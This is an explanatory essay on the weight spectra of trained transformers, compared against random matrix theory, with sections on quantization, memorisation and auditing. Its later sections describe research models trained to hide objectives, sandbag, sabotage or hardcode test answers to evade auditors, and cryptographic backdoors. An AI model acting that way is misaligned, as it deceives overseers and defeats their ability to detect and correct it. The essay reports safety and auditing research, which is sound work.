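A language model's weight file contains billions of small positive and negative numbers in no apparent order. Encrypted data also looks like noise, which might suggest that training has scrambled the weights. Random matrix theory, which describes the properties that large tables of random numbers share, provides a precise way to compare the weights with random numbers without knowing what any individual weight does.

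### What a random matrix looks like

We can write any weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one parts,

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the directions v₁, v₂, … are at right angles to one another, and so are u₁, u₂, …. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, s₁ times as long. The numbers s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of W, and the full list of them is its spectrum. These parts follow mechanically from W, so they need not correspond to separate mechanisms.

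Suppose W has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values when W is large. Nearly all of them lie between

σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n)).

For example, the MLP matrices in BERT, an early language model from Google, have m = 768 and n = 3,072. If σ = 0.02, then σ√n is about 1.11 and √(m/n) is 0.5, so the singular values should run from about 0.55 to 1.66.

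Training starts from random weights, so the singular values of every weight matrix at first follow the distribution expected for a random matrix. If some later fall outside that distribution's range, training has probably made the matrix entries depend on one another, even if each entry still looks like an ordinary random draw.

A matrix's shape also affects its spectrum, and according to *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025), this can distort comparisons between layers.

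The singular values of a square random matrix run from 0 to 2 in units of σ√n, while those of a random matrix four times as wide as it is tall run from 0.5 to 1.5. Two layers with different shapes can therefore have quite different spectra even when neither has learned anything.

### Where trained transformers depart from the law

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the law with the weights of BERT, a Pythia model with 410 million weights, and Llama-3.1-8B. They set σ separately for each matrix from the actual size of its entries, because training can shrink a whole matrix without giving it structure.

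In all three models, the query matrices, which help determine which tokens an attention head attends to, have singular values well above the upper bound. The attention-output matrices, which write a head's result back into the residual stream, stay much closer to the law. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, a theoretical analysis, also predicts isolated large singular values in the trained combination of query and key matrices.

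Staats and colleagues then tested whether the departures were related to the text the models read. They calculated the principal directions of the activations entering each matrix (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently) and compared each vᵢ with the closest one. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the cosine similarity was above 0.5 for directions whose singular values lay outside the predicted range and considerably lower for those inside it. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with its closest principal direction.

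Some alignment of this kind follows from how gradient descent works. Each term in the gradient for a weight matrix is an error signal multiplied by the activation that entered the matrix, so the updates build up along directions in which the activations are large. The alignment is good evidence that training changed those directions, but little evidence of what they do.

Staats and colleagues tested which singular values matter most in Pythia's weight matrices. They ranked each matrix's singular values by size and divided them into tenths. They then set one tenth to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured how much the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) rose on text from books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity a lot for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values raised it less. The attention-output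 matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had much effect.

The attention-output matrices did change during training, however. After 1,000 training steps, every type of matrix in one of Pythia's middle layers had begun to align with the activations, but the attention-output matrix later lost much of that alignment. A matrix can therefore look random at the end of training even if it did not look random earlier.

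### The small end of the spectrum

Some small singular values matter, even though one would expect them to be leftover noise. In Pythia's MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt the model's performance more than removing some of the middle tenths.

The shape of these matrices helps explain this. In the BERT-sized example, every singular value starts at 0.55 or more, so training can suppress a direction by pushing its value below that. A square matrix has many values near zero from the start, so such a change would stand out less. A direction's contribution to the output also depends on the size of the activations along it. A direction with a singular value of 0.4 contributes more than one with a value of 1 if its activations are ten times as large.

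Hsu and colleagues found in 2022 that small singular values were essential, while Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that removing them could improve performance. Staats and colleagues trace the disagreement to fine-tuning, a further round of training on a particular task. When they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. According to the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

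Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works largely through small singular values. They warn that compressing a model after safety training could erase some of that training, but they didn't test a safety-trained model. Their comparison also has another possible explanation, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing singular values only if they are removed beforehand.

### Disputes over trained spectra

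*Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* reports nearly the opposite result for attention-output matrices. Early in training with AdamW, a standard optimiser, these matrices and the second matrix of each MLP develop one singular value far larger than the rest. Timing may explain part of the conflict, since Staats and colleagues also saw structure appear early in an attention-output matrix and later fade. Still, the finding that attention-output matrices look random may not hold for all transformers.

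Researchers also disagree about the shape of the departures from the law. Some think a trained matrix consists of noise that obeys the law plus a few large singular values that carry what the network has learned. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, argue instead that the squared singular values λ of a well-trained layer follow a power law, with a density proportional to λ^(−α), and that α = 2 is ideal. *Diffract* (2026) describes exponents between 1.5 and 5 in well-trained models. On this view, no cut-off can separate what the network has learned from the noise, because a power law has no sharp edge between the two.

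Power laws don't fit every network. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices based on Random Matrix Theory* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) studied three small image classifiers for which statistical tests had rejected the power law. The number of singular values above the noise range still depended on the task. In the first layer of the simplest network, it was 51 out of 1,024 after training on handwritten digits and 226 after training on photographs, which are harder to classify. The networks' small size may explain the poor fit, because earlier work found heavier tails in larger networks. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) proposes a model in which the tail gets heavier as a matrix acquires more structure, even if no individual entry is unusually large.

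The optimiser also affects the we
ight spectra. Muon, a newer optimiser that many developers use in place of AdamW, makes each update the same size in all perpendicular directions. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) trained a 124-million-weight model with each optimiser. Muon produced more even spectra in every type of layer measured. Their entropy was 0.38 higher on average, equivalent to spreading the same total over about 46% more directions.

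The models with more even spectra also learned more. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a 160-million-weight model reached a loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after the same number of steps. They also trained models on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others, and Muon was much better at learning facts about the rare ones. Judging by large singular values alone would have wrongly suggested that the models trained with Muon had learned less.

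### Facts that look like noise

A simple model of memory shows how stored facts can produce a random-looking matrix. Wang and colleagues represent each fact as a pair of vectors, a key v for the question and a value u for the answer, and store all K facts in one matrix:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_K v_Kᵀ

If the keys are orthogonal unit vectors, and the values are too, each fact adds a singular value of exactly 1, so the singular values don't show which facts are important.

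Suppose a matrix W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns stores 10,000 facts, and all the keys and values are random vectors of length 1. Multiplying W by a key and comparing the result with every stored value gives the right answer a score of about 1 and each wrong answer a score of about 0, give or take 0.1, so the right answer almost always scores highest. But every entry of W is a sum of 10,000 small random terms, and W's spectrum is close to the Marchenko-Pastur law. W's statistics therefore show almost no sign that it contains a lookup table, even though it works nearly perfectly as one.

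Like the memorised phone book, such a matrix is unstructured, not obfuscated.

### Structure that singular values miss

A spectrum also leaves out most of the information in a matrix. Rotating the inputs or outputs of W changes the directions uᵢ or vᵢ but not the singular values, so rotating the residual stream, as described earlier, doesn't affect the spectrum. For the same reason, someone could choose the directions to implement almost any linear computation and still give the matrix the singular values of a random one.

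Even a simple pattern can be too weak to stand out in the spectrum. Suppose we add a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ to a random matrix. By a theorem that Nishikawa and colleagues apply to network weights, θuvᵀ produces a singular value above the noise range only if θ exceeds σ(mn)^(1/4). This threshold is about 0.78 in the BERT-sized example.

A part with θ = 0.7 would therefore leave the spectrum looking random. Yet for an input along v, it adds 0.7 to the output along u, where the random entries typically contribute only 0.02. A later layer that reads along u would receive a signal 35 times as strong as the noise. A network that has learned the direction can easily use the part, and a researcher who knows the direction can easily measure it.

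Other statistics can also miss learned structure. *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, using a measure from quantum physics. The measure splits a matrix's entries into two groups in many different ways and calculates how strongly the groups are related. A random matrix gives a smooth arch. The fine-tuning changes gave a similar curve with a dip in the middle, and in the value matrices this dip almost disappeared as full fine-tuning went on. By this measure, the changes to the value matrices looked more random as the model learned more.

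### Random layers that a network depends on

A layer can also look random because training has barely changed its weights. Staats and colleagues trained two small networks to sort photographs into ten categories. To produce this effect in one of them, they multiplied its final scores by 15 before converting them to probabilities. Tiny changes to the weights then had large effects on the answers, so the network could learn while its weights stayed very close to their random starting values, which researchers call lazy training.

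The lazy network, whose weights were closer to pure noise, reached 44% accuracy, and the ordinary one reached 53%. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values from the middle layers barely affected the ordinary network but significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy, even though those singular values looked the most like disposable noise.

In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of a network at their random starting weights and trained only the later ones. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained one. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network still had 50% accuracy, while the one with frozen layers dropped to chance.

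The frozen layers mix the image randomly, but they preserve enough information for later layers to learn to use that particular mixture. Information about the image is spread across all the directions, so removing any large group of them destroys some of it. Ordinary training concentrates the useful information in fewer directions. The frozen weights are essential and exactly random, but they contain no hidden algorithm because they were never trained. Any algorithm would be in the later layers, which learned to use the mixture.

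### Regular weights that nobody can read

We also can't infer random-looking weights from obfuscation, because an obfuscated program can have very regular weights. When someone copies an obfuscated logic circuit into a network, almost all the weights are 0 and the rest are 1 or −1. If each "and" gate in a layer has a weight of 1 on each of its two inputs and shares neither input with another gate, every singular value of the layer's weight matrix is exactly √2.

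No random matrix would have such a spectrum, so it would be easy to see that the weights were not noise. They could still resemble an obfuscated program, because an obfuscator hides the purpose of the connections and can do so even with gates arranged in a regular pattern.

### How coarsely the weights can be rounded

Compression measures how much precision a network needs instead of how its weights look. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Quantization compresses the network by rounding each weight to one of far fewer values, such as 16 at 4 bits or 4 at 2 bits.

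According to *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the best methods can round weights to 4 bits with almost no loss in performance, but performance drops sharply below that. At 2 bits, methods that round each weight separately reduce accuracy on question-answering tests to about 29%, close to what guessing would give. Methods that round small groups of weights together, using a list of common combinations, keep it at 63–66%. Much of the loss therefore comes from the rounding method, since a better method avoids it at the same size.

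*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found a similar abrupt failure in three models with 7 to 11 billion weights. Their success rates on 67 tasks ranged from 19% to 81% at 8 bits, but all three failed between 3 and 2 bits. The paper attributes where this happens to the rounding method, since the models differed in almost every other respect.

Good scores after rounding can hide a loss of stored facts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) measured the factual capacity of small models, with 25 million weights, that had learned large numbers of facts:

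| Precision | Capacity when rounded after training | Capacity when trained at that precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.71 | 1.59 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Three possible values | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The model could store more than half of the facts at four bits per weight, but only if it learned them at that precision. Ordinary training had stored them in finer differences between the weights, which rounding erased. The paper didn't test methods that round groups of weights together, and it notes that other researchers have made 3-bit models that remain usable on ordinary language tests. General skills seem to survive rounding better than densely packed facts.

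### How much a network can memorise

Memorisation experiments suggest how much random data a network's weights can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random sequences, which can only be memorised. As they added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights, which occupy 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, could store about 3.6 gigabytes of random data.

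Other estimates are lower than this figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with a different family of transformers and measured about 0.8 bits per weight. For the small add-on matrices that developers use to adapt existing models, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of up to 2 bits per weight. The estimate evidently depends on the network, the data and the training time.

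These figures are capacities, and nobody knows how much of that capacity a real language model uses for facts with no pattern. Morris and colleagues found that once the amount of ordinary text exceeds a model's capacity, the model begins to generalise and memorises less about individual examples. Still, a capacity of one or more bits per weight is ample for stored facts to make a matrix look random, so a hidden algorithm is not needed to explain the appearance.

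### Why tolerance doesn't make a network readable

A trained network often still works after rounding to 4 bits changes almost every weight, whereas changing a single gate in a cryptographic circuit usually ruins the output. This suggests that trained networks compute mostly by adding up many small contributions, so that small errors tend to cancel.

Surviving quantization is weak evidence against obfuscation. The weights in the copied logic circuit are all −1, 0 or 1, so 2-bit rounding can leave them unchanged. An obfuscated network of this kind would survive more rounding than any ordinary language model. Removing parts is a fairer test, unless the circuit's designer has built in spare copies of them.

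Trained networks often still work after much of them is removed. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) applied the Marchenko-Pastur law to activations and kept only the directions that stood out from the noise. This shrank BERT by about 80% and slightly raised its average accuracy on three language tasks. However, Ettori retrained the model after each cut, and each task was much narrower than general text prediction, so the discarded directions may still have mattered for other purposes.

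A network can tolerate errors in billions of its weights and still depend completely on a single one. Apple's *The "Super Weight"* describes a weight in Llama-7B whose removal makes the model produce gibberish.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide the clearest evidence that tolerance and readability are different. They calculated the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one token, position or transcoder latent on another. Every pair has its own virtual weight, so there are about 331 million of them.

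The virtual weights roughly follow a bell curve, but their effects on the model's predictions vary by ten orders of magnitude. Some of the large ones are useless or harmful. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such weights are a side effect of superposition, and the effects of other parts of the network usually outweigh them.

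Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. That still left roughly 100 million, far more than anyone could read, even though the network is very small. Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of virtual weights do something useful, but they suspect that a better choice of features would greatly reduce that number.

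## Whether a mostly readable network can still contain an unreadable part

Most of the evidence so far describes what networks do on ordinary inputs. Someone could accept all of it and still suspect that a model contains a small mechanism nobody can read, perhaps one that makes it misbehave in rare circumstances. The argument goes like this:

1. The share of a network that researchers can explain is an average over ordinary inputs.
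2. Researchers mostly study whatever is easiest to study.
3. A behaviour that matters a great deal may be rare and may use few weights.
4. So a network can score well on every average and still contain something important that nobody has explained.

A network's average readability does not limit what could be hidden in it, but this gives no reason to think that anything is hidden, or that a hidden mechanism would be unreadable once found.

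### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model behaves normally on all but one in a million inputs, and an explanation of the model captures everything except the abnormal behavior. If the explanation gives the model's actual next token a probability of one in 500 million on those rare inputs, the loss there is about 20, but this adds only 0.00002 to the average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition raised the average loss by about 500 times as much, or 0.01, even with every part switched on. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructed nothing on the rare inputs, its fraction of variance unexplained would rise by about 0.000001. That fraction is already 0.22 for the best Gemma dictionary.

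Random testing does little better. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of triggering the behaviour, and a 95% chance requires about three million inputs. Yet a model that answers 100 million questions a day would show the behaviour about 100 times a day.

The mechanism could also be small. A rank-one part of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 8,192 numbers, about a millionth of the weights in an eight-billion-weight model. A part that small would have to rely on the rest of the network to detect the trigger and carry out the response. An unreadable mechanism would probably need many more weights, because known forms of obfuscation add a lot of overhead. Even so, a million weights would be about 0.01% of the model.

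### Unexplored parts and unreadable parts

Researchers favour easy cases. Lindsey and colleagues took their published examples from the quarter of prompts on which their method gave satisfying insight, and Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits that looked simple. Measures that cover a whole network, such as an SAE's error, avoid this selection because they include everything the model does on ordinary text. But they are averages, so they have the problem just described and, like the selected examples, provide little evidence about rare behaviour.

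Rare behaviour is hard to test for even when someone knows what to look for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an AI agent that writes tests for a behaviour a researcher has named. Its tests separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

A mechanism that nobody has examined may still be easy to read. The difficulty with a rare behaviour is usually finding an input that triggers it. Once researchers have one, they can record the activations and trace the computation as they would for any other prompt. The argument from averages provides no evidence of obfuscation, which would be a further obstacle.

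### Why a rare behaviour may leave traces

A network has to learn a behaviour from something in its training data. Even if only one millionth of a ten-trillion-token training set encourages the behaviour, that is ten million tokens, which someone could find by searching. The mechanism that produces the behaviour also has to read from the residual stream and produce output that later layers can use, so it will probably reuse representations from the rest of the network. A developer also has the training data and earlier versions of the model, whereas someone attacking an obfuscated program normally has only the finished code.

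An accidental fault in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates all three points. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated the fault in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a new tool made from two copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately.

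The descriptions indicated that the model had settled on the user's supposed native language well before it began to reply. In one case, descriptions from before the word "vodka" in the prompt already mentioned Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The tool's descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and check them by other means, as they did here with the training data.

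Training history can also show where to look for a fault. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied a fault that nobody had planted, the tendency of models to give in to a user's opinion. It identified the 20% of test questions on which a finished 70-billion-weight model, Tülu-3, gave in most under pressure, and then tried to predict them from other models. The list from the previous training stage of Tülu-3 was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from a model trained differently from the same base and about 20% for random choice.

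These replies have limits. A model can combine things it learned from many separate documents into a behaviour that appears nowhere in its training data, so there may be no single passage that explains it. Reusing familiar representations makes a mechanism's input and output easier to read, but the steps in between could still be obscure. The training history helps only people who have it and have some idea of what to search for. The language fault was also noticeable to anyone who saw the output, whereas a behaviour that appears once in a million inputs could easily be missed.

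### Looking for a planted objective

Auditing experiments test these replies more directly. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group tries to find out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known of these experiments in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

The researchers built their model from Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. First, they trained it further on text that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 strange preferences. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. Second, the researchers taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing why. The auditors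 had to discover the single objective behind the odd behaviour, which was to do whatever reward models were thought to score highly.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams succeeded. The teams' methods included inspecting which SAE latents were active, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended heavily on the training data. The SAE's training data also included the invented documents. When Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on those documents but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have served partly as a way to search the training data.

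The auditors found an objective that someone had tried to conceal, but the experiment shows only a limited amount about weights because much of their evidence came from a source that an analyst of an obfuscated program wouldn't have.

Later experiments on the same model separate the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives success rates for agents without access to the training data, which can be set beside those from 2025:

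| Auditor | Training data available | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent, 2025 | Yes | 13% |
| Many AI agents pooling their findings, 2025 | Yes | 42% |
| AI agent with a natural language autoencoder, 2026 | No | 12–15% |
| AI agent with other interpretability tools, 2026 | No | Under 3% |

The 2025 and 2026 agents used different models and software, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. They suggest that the hidden objective can sometimes be read from the network. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known biases of reward models. The choice of layer mattered a lot. A version of the tool trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

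The agents succeeded in only 12–15% of runs, but the network was the same each time. The runs differed only in what the agent tried and how it interpreted the results, so the failures don't show that the objective was unreadable.

### Evidence from an open copy

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They left five biases out of the training stage that rewarded the model for acting on its biases, but the finished model acted on those five as well. The invented documents had described them, so an auditor who searched only the rewarded examples would have missed the source of those five behaviors.

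The copy also gives some evidence that new behaviour reuses old representations. The researchers applied an SAE trained on the original Llama, before the hidden objective existed. One of its latents was active during several behaviours that looked unrelated: recommending films for no reason, adding needless decimal places and urging people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. But in the original model, the same latent responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers don't know whether an auditor would have worked out what it meant.

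Comparing the model with its earlier version reveals more. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the words whose scores change most between the two versions. On this model, it found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, even though the model had been trained to conceal them. It also repeatedly found "AI", which hints at the biases' common theme.

### Results on other planted behaviours

AuditBench provides a larger sample than one model with one objective. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, and each version was then trained against confessing in one of two ways. Some behaviours are conditional, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

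An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, and it did not examine the network's internals.

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. The hardest group averaged a 22.2% success rate across all tools.

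These figures partly measure the agent's skill. For example, the internal evidence was readable in two models, but it helped the agent with only one. The first model cheats on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never identified the cheating. In the second model, which opposes AI regulation, SAE latents about regulation and criticism of governments led the agent to the right subject, and its success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

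In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher identified saboteurs that an automated agent missed. The team trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to evade an audit, and mixed them with two harmless versions. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each model. Using those results, the researcher correctly sorted all five models into saboteurs and harmless versions within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs.

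The agent missed the sabotage because it averaged its findings over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour of other kinds. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, and some transcripts contained an explicit statement of the goal. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This is the problem described at the start of the section, although here the evidence was in plain English.

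Auditors also lost the contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which they tried to identify models that hide their abilities in tests. They received five models and classified one correctly. When they were allowed to train the models further, they got two right, still fewer than expected from guessing. The builders had given the harmless models odd habits, which caused false alarms as intended. However, training on a single correct answer was enough to make every sandbagging model show its full ability. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. A developer may therefore be able to get rid of a hidden behaviour without understanding its mechanism.

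None of these experiments tested a trigger nearly as rare as one in a million. Treutlein and colleagues point out that some of their saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of tests on ordinary users' coding tasks, and the audit still caught them. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would have had about a 0.2% chance of appearing in 2,100 random ones. Auditors choose their conversations deliberately, so their real chances depend on how well they can guess what triggers the behaviour.

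### How far planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text, then subtracted the original's activations from the finetuned model's. When they added this difference to the finetuned model's activations, the model wrote text like its finetuning material, even in reply to an unrelated request.

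An AI agent with this information identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. The models had apparently learned to represent the training subject all the time, because every training example shared it. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training removed most of the trace.

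Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made a more controlled comparison. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion weights. They adjusted the methods so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

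On average, the oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers instead worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how an unplanned behaviour would arise, and 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Contrary to Minder and colleagues' results, adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. Readability also varied with the quirk and the model, so the success rate for one planted behaviour doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

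The low figures are not evidence of obfuscation, because the oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. There is no obvious reason for a preference for Italian food to be active while a model discusses something else, and an inactive mechanism may leave nothing to read. To show that the mechanism itself was unreadable, researchers would need to try to explain it while it was active, and fail.

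In other respects, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones. The people who built the AuditBench models trained them not to confess, and the builders in Taylor and colleagues' contest designed theirs to mislead the auditors. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that developed the same behaviour by itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, or might become harder to catch by adapting to resist investigation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will help as much with natural ones.

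Researchers have traced some natural cases, such as the language fault, which suggests that ordinary investigation can work. But these cases are a biased sample, because nobody can list the natural behaviours that investigators have missed.

### Why a deliberate builder is different

Christiano and colleagues and earlier researchers have shown, in different settings, that under standard cryptographic assumptions someone can deliberately give a network a behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. A network can therefore be readable almost everywhere and still contain an unreadable part.

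Someone who builds an unreadable part on purpose can insert a finished mechanism that gradient descent would struggle to reach, even if the mechanism doesn't improve the model's predictions. They can also test it against known inspection methods before releasing the model, and destroy the records afterwards. Ordinary training does neither, though Haralambiev suggests that safety training might accidentally reward concealment.

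The origin of a model therefore matters as much as its average readability. A person who downloads weights from an unknown source has no training record to check, and can't rule out by inspecting the weights that someone deliberately built in an unreadable part.
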